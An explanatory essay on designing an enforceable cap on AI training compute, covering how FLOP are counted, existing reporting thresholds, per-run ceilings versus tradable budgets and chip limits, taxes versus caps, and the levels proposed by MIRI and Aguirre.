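# Designing a binding cap on AI training compute, and how other rules affect it

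## What a binding cap on training compute is

A cap on training compute is an enforceable limit on the amount of computation ("compute") that developers may use to train AI models. Compute is one of the main inputs to AI, along with data, algorithms and skilled staff, and since about 2010 developers have made models more capable in large part by using more of it. A government could therefore ration compute to slow or stop this growth in capability. A European Union law and a short-lived United States executive order both refer to training compute, but only to identify models for closer scrutiny, whereas a cap would make some training unlawful.

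No government appears to have such a cap in force as of December 2026. Evidence on how one would work therefore comes from research on how AI models improve, published figures on existing models, and carbon markets, in which governments have capped emissions and issued tradable permits for about two decades.

### What the limit would count

Training compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. The totals for large models are usually written as powers of ten. 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ is ten times as much.

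A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. In a training run, computers feed the model text in small pieces called tokens (short words or parts of words), compare each prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Developers begin with pre-training, which uses a broad mass of data. In post-training, they fine-tune the model on narrower material or use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. Post-training traditionally took far less compute than pre-training, though this is truer of 2024's models than of later ones trained with heavy reinforcement learning. Inference is the use of the finished model. Answering one user takes very little compute, but a popular model serves so many requests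 that inference can eventually consume more compute than training did.

For pre-training, AI researchers use a simple estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to change each parameter takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total from two to six. For models that activate only some of their parameters on each token, the formula includes only the active ones.

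Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the total. A developer chooses both numbers before the run begins, so it can calculate the total in advance.

An inspector can also calculate this total from the hardware. Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips, each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training runs them at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second and need about 18 days for the run. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models describe both the hardware method and the one based on the model's architecture. The two methods use different records, so in principle each can be used to check the other.

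*The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that there is no agreed standard for what the total should include, and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. EU law uses a broader cumulative total that also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The same model can therefore have two valid totals, so "training compute" has to mean the FLOP used to produce a model, as defined by the rule in question.

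### Why regulators look at compute at all

Compute is the input to AI that a government can most easily control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make this argument most fully in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold, whereas people can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Compute also comes in countable units. Only a few firms can design the best chips, fabricate them, or make the lithography machines that print them, so a regulator would have few companies to monitor.

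Developers can also estimate how many FLOP a training run will use before it starts. Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, and some other possible measures, such as the number of users, are available only after release. An advance estimate is close to a necessity for a rule that forbids something, because a developer needs to know whether a run is lawful before starting it.

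A cap on training compute is of interest only because compute is related to what models can do. Researchers have trained many models of different sizes and found that a model's average prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve as compute grows together with parameters and data. These regularities are called scaling laws. Practical skills also improve, but less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. The article replies that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either right or wrong. On either view, compute is a rough guide to capability, and it becomes less accurate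 as algorithms improve.

### Thresholds that forbid nothing

A reporting threshold is a compute level above which a developer takes on duties but can still lawfully train the model. The main example in force is the European Union's. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text with amendments to July 2026), a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and hence "systemic risk". Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that providers can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do.

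A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the system secure. The 70-billion-parameter model above, at 6.3 × 10²⁴, would fall below the threshold on pre-training alone. Training it on 25 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would bring it to 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold but still lawful.

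The American threshold was ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, called for reports from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It did not prohibit any training run, however large. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI after training, lists the European threshold as in force and the American one as revoked.

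Much of the published case for using compute is a case for thresholds like these, and only part of it applies to a cap. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. This imperfection matters less for a threshold, because a developer whose harmless model exceeds it only has to run some unnecessary tests. A cap would prevent anyone from building that model, while a dangerous model just under the cap would remain lawful. For this reason, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of thresholds, argues that compute should determine only which models are tested, and that the test results should determine any restrictions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* likewise treats the threshold as a filter that triggers further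 scrutiny.

A supporter of caps can answer this by assuming that, for some risks, tests on a finished model come too late, because the harm could begin during training or the developer could be unable to contain the model. Sastry and colleagues allow for this possibility. They recommend compute-based controls only for risks that justify acting in advance, and they list "compute caps", enforced through physical limits on the connections between chips, as one possible mechanism. They also note that the paper's many contributors disagree widely about which mechanisms would be desirable. Whether a cap is worth the harmless models it would prevent depends heavily on how many risks are of this kind, and the scaling research cannot settle that.

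### Whether any government has enacted a cap

The closest thing to a cap before a national legislature is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally defines an advanced AI system as one that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The European law uses the same threshold to require notification rather than to stop training.

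Both versions of the bill went to committee, and neither has become law. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that Sanders planned to revive it when the new Congress met in January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, listed "speed limits" on AI that improves itself among five principles for possible legislation.

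Export controls are not caps, because they govern who may obtain compute but do not limit how much of it a developer with lawful access may use for training. For example, in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to data centres that may supply computing power to Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. The conclusion that no true cap exists rests on news coverage and legal commentary, not on a search of every country's statutes, so an obscure national or local measure could still prove it wrong.

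### When a cap binds

A cap on training compute is legally binding if the state can punish those who exceed it. It is binding in the economist's sense if it is lower than what developers would otherwise use, so that it changes what they do. A statute banning training runs above 10³⁰ FLOP would currently change nothing, even if it carried long prison terms, because no developer has come close to that figure. A ban on runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would constrain developers immediately, since the largest models had already passed that level by 2024. From here on, "binding" alone has the economic sense, and a "slack" cap is one above what developers would use anyway.

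A cap can apply to each model separately, as the ban in the House bill would during the pause, or to everyone's training together. The second form, a total budget, limits the sum of training compute that all covered developers use in a period, such as a year. As in carbon markets, the regulator can issue allowances, each of which permits its holder to use one unit of compute. If a unit were 10²⁴ FLOP, training the 70-billion-parameter model would take 6.3 allowances. Developers surrender allowances to match the compute they have used, and the regulator may let them buy and sell allowances.

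Suppose, using invented figures, that developers would use 100 units of training compute in a year if there were no cap. The regulator sets a total budget of 80 units and issues 80 allowances, so developers cannot lawfully do 20 units of the training they wanted to do. If developers may trade the scarce allowances, a price emerges, which settles near the value of the least valuable training that still goes ahead. Without trade, the regulator's method of handing out allowances determines who goes without, and some of the lost training may be worth more than some of the training that goes ahead.

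If the regulator instead issues 120 allowances for the same 100 units of demand, developers do all the training they had planned and 20 allowances are left over. The price of an allowance falls to about zero, unless holders can save the spare ones for a later year when they expect scarcity. Only the first cap reduces training, even though the law, the inspectors and the penalties could be identical in both cases.

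A cap can start or stop binding as demand for training compute changes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that the compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. That rate describes individual models, and total demand may grow faster or slower. If total demand quadrupled each year, it would rise from 100 units to 120 in about seven weeks, and a cap of 120 would begin to bind without any decision by the regulator. If a slump in AI investment instead cut demand from 100 to 70, a cap of 80 would stop binding.

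## Choosing what to limit and whom to cover

A regulator can limit the size of each model, the total training that everyone does, or the number of chips available for training. All three limits could allow the same amount of training in a given year but differ in who may build the largest model, what inspectors have to see, and who profits from the scarcity.

### A ceiling on each run

A per-run ceiling bans training any single model with more than a stated amount of compute. Developers can still train as many smaller models as they like and run finished models without limit. Under a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, one developer could lawfully train twenty models at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, for a total of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A ceiling therefore suits a regulator who fears one very capable model, but it does little to slow the growth of training overall.

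Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four specify a ceiling. All four are from 2025: *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al.), and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al.). The last is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival.

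| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, licence above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, licence above 10¹⁸ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
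| MIRI (Scher and colleagues) | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | Monitoring above 16 H100 chips |

The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be lawful under every proposal except MIRI's, although two would require a licence if its training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Some models already in public use were trained with more compute than MIRI's ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

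MIRI's separate limit on post-training would affect developers more now than it would have two years ago. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, which estimates that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects that it will take 55% in late 2026.

To enforce a cap, an inspector must know how much compute each large run used and be confident that no large run was hidden. Developers' records and hardware logs can show the compute of a declared run, and an inspector can check them by repeating part of the run. Hidden runs are harder to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that performs roughly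 10¹⁵ operations per second, and researchers use it as a unit for counting other chips.) The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building.

A hidden facility matters more when the ceiling is low. Running at 40% of full speed, 1,000 H100s would take roughly a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, ten months to reach 10²⁵ and 79 years to reach 10²⁷. A facility too small for satellites to pick out could break MIRI's ceiling within weeks, but could not realistically break Aguirre's.

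MIRI proposes prohibiting more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Enforcing a low ceiling this way would require the coalition to locate the world's existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and, at first, give inspectors continuous physical access to them.

A ceiling would probably benefit companies that already own models above it. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using current AI, so these companies could continue to sell models that no newcomer could lawfully match in scale. Developers with better algorithms or data would also benefit, because competitors could no longer outspend them on a single training run.

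### A budget for everyone's training

A total budget limits the compute used for all covered training, but not who does the training or how large each model is. If the regulator issues 80 allowances of 10²⁴ FLOP each, 80 developers could each train one small model, or the richest developer could buy every allowance and train a single model at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator worried about the largest model would also need a ceiling on the compute used to train each model.

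*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph's article for the World Economic Forum, contains the clearest proposal of this kind for training. A regulator would use compute and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are "high-stakes", then issue tradable permits for a fixed total of compute on those runs in each period. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings would help set a multiplier on the number of permits the developer needs.

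Suppose two developers each plan a run of 10 units. One has a multiplier of 0.8 and needs 8 permits, while the other has a multiplier of 1.5 and needs 15. (These figures are invented, since Christoph gives neither a cap nor a scale of multipliers.) Safety work would save a developer money in proportion to the price of a permit. The multipliers would also affect the total FLOP allowed under a fixed number of permits.

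Inspectors have more to check under a budget than under a ceiling. Understating a run by 5% helps a developer evade a ceiling only if the run is close to the limit, but it always saves the developer allowances under a budget. Inspectors must also tell training apart from inference, because developers can do both on the same chips and only training needs allowances. Christoph points out that cloud companies already meter chip use by the hour, and he proposes random audits with escalating penalties instead of constant surveillance. But metering shows only how long a chip ran, so a regulator would need further records to know what it was doing. Christoph also expects developers to split their work into pieces too small to count as high-stakes.

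Who gains from a budget depends mainly on how the regulator hands out the allowances. If an allowance trades at $10 million (another invented figure), 80 free allowances are worth $800 million to whoever receives them. If the regulator auctions the allowances, the government gets that money instead. Christoph would spend part of the proceeds on evaluators and auditors in countries that lack them. Trade favours the developers that can pay most, and their training may not be the most valuable to the public.

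*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a detailed allowance scheme for AI that deliberately excludes training. It would limit the power used for inference, to reduce AI's energy use and help smaller companies compete. Bornstein and Bedi think that limiting the compute used for development would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. A cap on training alone would leave inference unlimited, and they estimate that a company answering 2.5 billion requests a day uses around 10²⁷ FLOP a year on inference, about as much as training a leading model takes.

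Their method of allocating free allowances shows how a scheme can have tradable permits without a fixed total. A company's allocation is:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the FLOP that the company already uses, the benchmark is an approved amount of power per FLOP, and the assistance factor lets the regulator favour or penalise particular companies. If every company doubles its output and the other terms stay the same, the regulator issues twice as many allowances. A company that exactly meets the benchmark, with an assistance factor of 1, receives enough to continue as before. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and total FLOP to fall with it. The formula does not guarantee this, because if a company's power use per FLOP falls as fast as the benchmark, its smaller allocation still covers the same number of operations.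 A regulator who wants a binding cap would have to set the total first and then divide it among companies.

### A limit on chips

A hardware limit restricts the stock or production of AI chips, so it limits inference as well as training. Owners can still choose how to divide their chips between the two, and they can train for longer to use more compute. By the same rough calculation as before, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year of uninterrupted training and twice that in two years. A chip limit therefore restrains the speed of training more than the eventual size of a model, unless the regulator adds a ceiling. The limits on FLOP per second in the table above work similarly.

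Inspectors would have to track chips instead of training runs. New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Chips already sold are harder to find. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, which would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

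Inspectors need to know what each chip computes only if the limit covers how chips are used as well as how many there are. Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), judge that rules for AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years, given a serious effort. One scheme would require special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, trusted by all sides, that could check sensitive records without revealing them. Nobody has yet run such a system between rival states.

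Owners of existing chips would gain from a hardware limit, since scarcity would raise the rent they can charge. Chipmakers would sell fewer chips but might charge more for each.

In January 2025, the United States came close to limiting hardware by country with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule capped chip exports to countries that were neither close allies nor under an arms embargo. Each country's standard allocation for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of "total processing performance", or about 50,000 H100s, though approved companies could obtain more through other routes. American cloud companies using one of those routes had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes this condition as a way of keeping the country at the centre of frontier training. In May 2025, two days before companies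 had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Even in force, the rule would not have capped the world's compute, because a chip denied to one country could still go to an American data centre.

*AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, describes a much larger hardware limit. The AI Futures Project offers this scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, governments led by the United States and China agree to slow AI, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Member countries cap their production of robots and compute at fourfold growth a year, and companies trade permits for both. By 2032, the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a robot permit costs about $200,000.

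Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview about the plan, instead describe a cap of one doubling a year. Over five years, that would multiply the total by 32, compared with 1,024 under the fourfold annual growth given in the scenario's own text. Either cap would let compute grow very quickly, but could still bind if companies would otherwise have produced even more.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that this growth would make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous, since countries would resume the race with far more chips than they have today. The plan's answer is that each side could destroy the other's compute if the deal broke down. That requires the threat to be credible and stable, and a fixed stock of chips would depend on it less. Another difficulty is that the limits do not cover ordinary consumer chips at first. According to Astral Codex Ten's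 *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan would extend permits to these chips, or have manufacturers redesign them so they could not train AI, if production were on track to reach about twice its current level.

### Whether a tax would do the same job

A government could also charge developers for each FLOP and let them decide how much to use. Bornstein and Bedi list such a tax among the alternatives to permits, and their own model shows how close the two can be. In it, a company chooses its compute, x, by weighing better performance against cost. It uses

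x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

where a is the ordinary cost of a FLOP, b is the price of the allowance for it, and k describes how quickly extra compute improves performance. With k = 1, an allowance price equal to the ordinary cost would cut compute by about 29%. A tax of b would have exactly the same effect. The number of allowances the company received does not appear in the formula, because using an allowance costs it the chance to sell one. The authors also assume that the price is above zero, which holds only if allowances are scarce.

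The two instruments come apart when the regulator does not know what compute is worth to developers. If developers value it more than expected, a tax lets training rise above the intended level, while a cap holds training steady and lets the price rise. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out which mistake costs more in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). For a simple case with straight-line curves, his result can be written for compute as:

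advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here b is redefined as how steeply the harm from one more unit of compute rises as the total grows. How steeply a unit's value to developers falls is c, and σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about that value. A positive result favours the tax and a negative one favours the cap. If c is 1 and σ² is 100, a b of 4 gives −150, so the cap is better, while a b of 0.25 gives +37.5, so the tax is better. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured b or c for training compute.

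Supporters of a cap can argue that AI harm rises steeply with compute. If training beyond some level risked catastrophe, a tax that let developers go slightly past it could be disastrous. This argument holds only if the regulator knows roughly where that level is. If it could be anywhere from 80 units to 800, with equal probability, each extra unit in that range adds the same expected harm, so b is zero and a tax is better under the formula. The case for a cap is strongest when the dangerous level is probably close to the planned limit and catastrophe becomes much more likely just beyond it.

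Uncertainty about the harm does not by itself favour a cap over a tax, because it affects both equally as long as it is unrelated to developers' demand for compute. But for AI the two may well be related. A better algorithm could make each FLOP both more valuable to a developer and more dangerous to everyone else. Under a tax, developers would then use more compute just when it is more dangerous. Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that this kind of correlation shifts the balance towards a quantity limit. This is a better argument for a cap on training than a general appeal to catastrophe, although it still rests on a guess about how value and danger move together.

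The formula compares totals, so it is little help in assessing a per-run ceiling. If the risk comes mainly from the largest model, a uniform tax is a weak safeguard because a rich enough developer can pay it and train the model anyway. Governments can also combine the instruments, for instance by setting a minimum price for allowances under a cap.

### Companies or models

The regulator must also decide whom the limit applies to. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers rather than to individual models. They suggest that the rules take effect based on a trigger such as a company's spending on AI research and development. Many risks depend on how a company behaves, including how well it protects its models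 from theft and how it uses unreleased models internally, and a rule tied to one model may miss them. Training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. A spending trigger would spare universities and small firms while covering all the work of a leading developer.

A rule that covers only developers above a spending threshold could miss a newcomer that builds a dangerous model cheaply. A company might also split its work across several legal entities to stay below the threshold, although the regulator can prevent some of this by treating companies under common control as one. California's 2025 law on frontier AI considers both training compute and company size. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and adds duties for those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

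There is a strong case for applying a cap to companies, but the regulator must also choose what to count. A company's size, measured by revenue or research spending, can determine whether it needs allowances, but neither measure limits training. With a total budget, it makes sense to cover companies and count the compute each one uses across all its models. A per-run ceiling should apply to everyone, because its purpose is to prevent anyone from building a model that exceeds it.

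A cap must also specify where the training it covers takes place. The American chip export rule of November 2026 counts rented compute abroad as Chinese if the customer's ultimate parent company is Chinese. But according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the rule does not yet cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. A training cap that applied only to American companies, or only to data centres in the United States, would leave similar gaps.

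### One country or many

A cap in one country restrains only that country's developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also think that a pause by both countries, without global enforcement, would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, so MIRI wants a worldwide treaty.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, is more optimistic about the United States acting alone. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. This is based partly on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. That advantage should put American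 developers about 13 months ahead, but Chinese developers close about half the gap through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would also have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

The same figures give a rough estimate of a cap's effect. A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. A cap that halved American training compute would cut the lead to about 10 months, before accounting for distillation. A cap that froze American compute while Chinese compute doubled every year would eliminate the lead in four years. Whether Chinese compute could grow that fast depends on China's supply of chips. ChinaTalk's November article estimates that about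 a fifth of China's compute is rented abroad, where the new American rule could restrict it.

These estimates are uncertain. ChinaTalk calls the evidence on distillation scarce and notes that estimates vary widely. The six-to-seven-month gap is also based on public release dates, but American developers often keep their best models private for months, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead. Better estimates might still not settle whether to act alone. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian states. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

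## Setting the first level and saying what counts towards it

A government that has decided what to limit still needs a starting number and a rule for measuring developers' training against it. It has to choose the two together, because a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that leaves out half of the relevant computation is in practice a limit of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### From a feared capability to a number

A regulator could reach a first level in five steps. It names the capability it wants to prevent, estimates how much compute a developer would need to build a model with that capability, allows for better algorithms and data arriving before the rule takes effect, takes off a safety margin, and checks that inspectors could enforce the result without catching ordinary computing. The three middle steps amount to a short formula:

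first level = D / (gᵗ × m)

Here D is the compute that a dangerous model would need with today's methods, g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year, t is the number of years before the rule takes effect, and m is the safety margin. Suppose D is 10²⁶ FLOP, g is 3, t is 2 and m is 10. The first level is then 10²⁶ / (3² × 10), or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The value of g comes from research, but the other inputs are invented.

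The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of D, and scaling laws alone cannot provide that estimate because they predict only a model's average prediction error. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that a regulator would also have to connect prediction error to some practical ability, for instance through test scores, and then show that the test reflects what the model can do in real use. Scaling laws also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, while both are improving quickly. The paper concludes that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligent AI, an automated AI researcher or any other notably dangerous system.

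AI companies have not published a figure either. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits and stay within them until researchers can better understand and monitor AI. He did not specify the first limit or when it might begin, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026).

A regulator can still reason about the dangerous level without knowing it. Suppose it believes that, with today's methods, the level lies between 10²⁵ and 10³⁰ FLOP, with an equal chance for each of the five tenfold steps in that range. (This range is invented too.) A ceiling of 10²⁷ then leaves a 40% chance that someone could lawfully train a dangerous model. If efficiency tripled each year for two years, the whole range would move down by almost one step and the chance would rise to nearly 60%. A ceiling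 of 10²⁴ leaves no such chance in either case, but it also forbids every model between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷, many of which would probably be harmless. The choice depends on how bad a dangerous model would be compared with the value of the harmless ones, and on whether the regulator trusts its range.

### Why MIRI chose a level below existing models

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training at 10²³ FLOP, and requires approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP. These limits are meant to prevent superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues also want to stop earlier, before anyone builds an AI that can automate AI research.

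A cap with a different aim could be set at a different level. For example, MIRI says someone worried about job losses might want to prevent any model better than existing ones, because even a small improvement could put people out of work. MIRI itself hopes that superintelligence is some way beyond the best existing models, but it recommends keeping new models below the frontier because it cannot tell how far away it is.

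Scher and colleagues had no estimate of D, so they based the thresholds on existing models. They estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban begins at a third of that, 10²⁴ FLOP. They would let people train below 10²² FLOP without approval because models trained with around that much compute have so far appeared innocuous. MIRI calls the result a gamble. It is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP will not be enough for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the treaty begins, and that 10²² FLOP will not be enough even if some researchers secretly improve their methods afterwards.

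MIRI defends a low limit by comparing the world to a driver in thick fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but has almost no idea how far away it is, and so should brake hard. As evidence that dangerous abilities may be near, it notes that AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and that OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This evidence does not tie those abilities to any amount of compute. The comparison also assumes that stopping does little harm compared with going over the cliff, which opponents of a low limit dispute.

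The third step, allowing for efficiency gains, makes the limit less strict than it looks. MIRI imagined the treaty taking effect one to two years after it chose the number. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on the treaty's first day would match one trained with 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the number was chosen. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B all fall within that range or at its edge. By this arithmetic, which is not MIRI's, the delay alone could close the whole gap between the limit and the near-frontier models of 2025. MIRI also suspects that recent progress has been much faster than threefold. The draft dates from late 2025, so about a year has already passed, and a treaty that began in 2029 would need a lower limit to have the effect MIRI intended.

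The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and anyone could download many of them. Since no government could take these back, the draft limits only their further training, which it treats as post-training and bans above 10²³ FLOP. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, this permits further training using up to about 2.5% of the original compute.

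That may still be enough to make a large difference. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, estimated that improvements made after pre-training could raise a model's capabilities as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would, and noted that some of these techniques need very little compute. If a developer could get even a fivefold gain within the 10²³ limit, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵. Heim therefore advised regulators to build a buffer into the first level. In the formula above, his range would mean setting m to at least 5 and perhaps 20, before allowing for any doubt about D. Developers spent far less on post-training in 2024, so his estimate may now be too low.

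Scher and colleagues point out that governments have agreed to numerical limits below existing levels before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, several powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up thousands of nuclear warheads. These precedents offer little help in choosing a limit for compute, though. Negotiators in 1922 knew roughly what a warship of a given size could do, whereas negotiators today would know less about what a model trained with a given amount of compute could do.

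### The case for a higher level

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a ban that begins at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's threshold. Aguirre explains his number less than MIRI does. It was larger than the training compute of any system that existed in March 2025, and he says a larger or smaller figure might prove justified as people learn more about how capability grows with compute. He describes compute as a very imperfect proxy for capability and risk, but says a cap on it can serve as a "hard backstop" because inspectors can measure it.

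The level is higher partly because Aguirre gives the cap a narrower purpose, which is to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He accepts that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent human-level AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low, and he relies on other rules for that. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would be liable for any harm those systems caused, even without fault, and the riskiest systems would need approval before training. A developer could avoid this stricter liability by staying at or below a tenth of the cap. A second cap would limit how fast a finished model could run. A government that adopted the 10²⁷ figure without the other rules would get much less protection than Aguirre intends.

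A cap set above the largest existing model constrains no one at first, which makes it easier to introduce because no developer has to abandon a product or cancel a run already under way. If the largest models keep growing four- to fivefold a year, a cap at ten times the size of the largest one would begin to bind in about a year and a half. Until then, developers could lawfully train models larger than any that people have experience with, and they might find out what size is dangerous by training a model that large.

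Critics of low limits make the opposite complaint, that these limits forbid models already shown to be tolerable. People have used dozens of models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI itself judged that the frontier models of the time, which were far above its limit, were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

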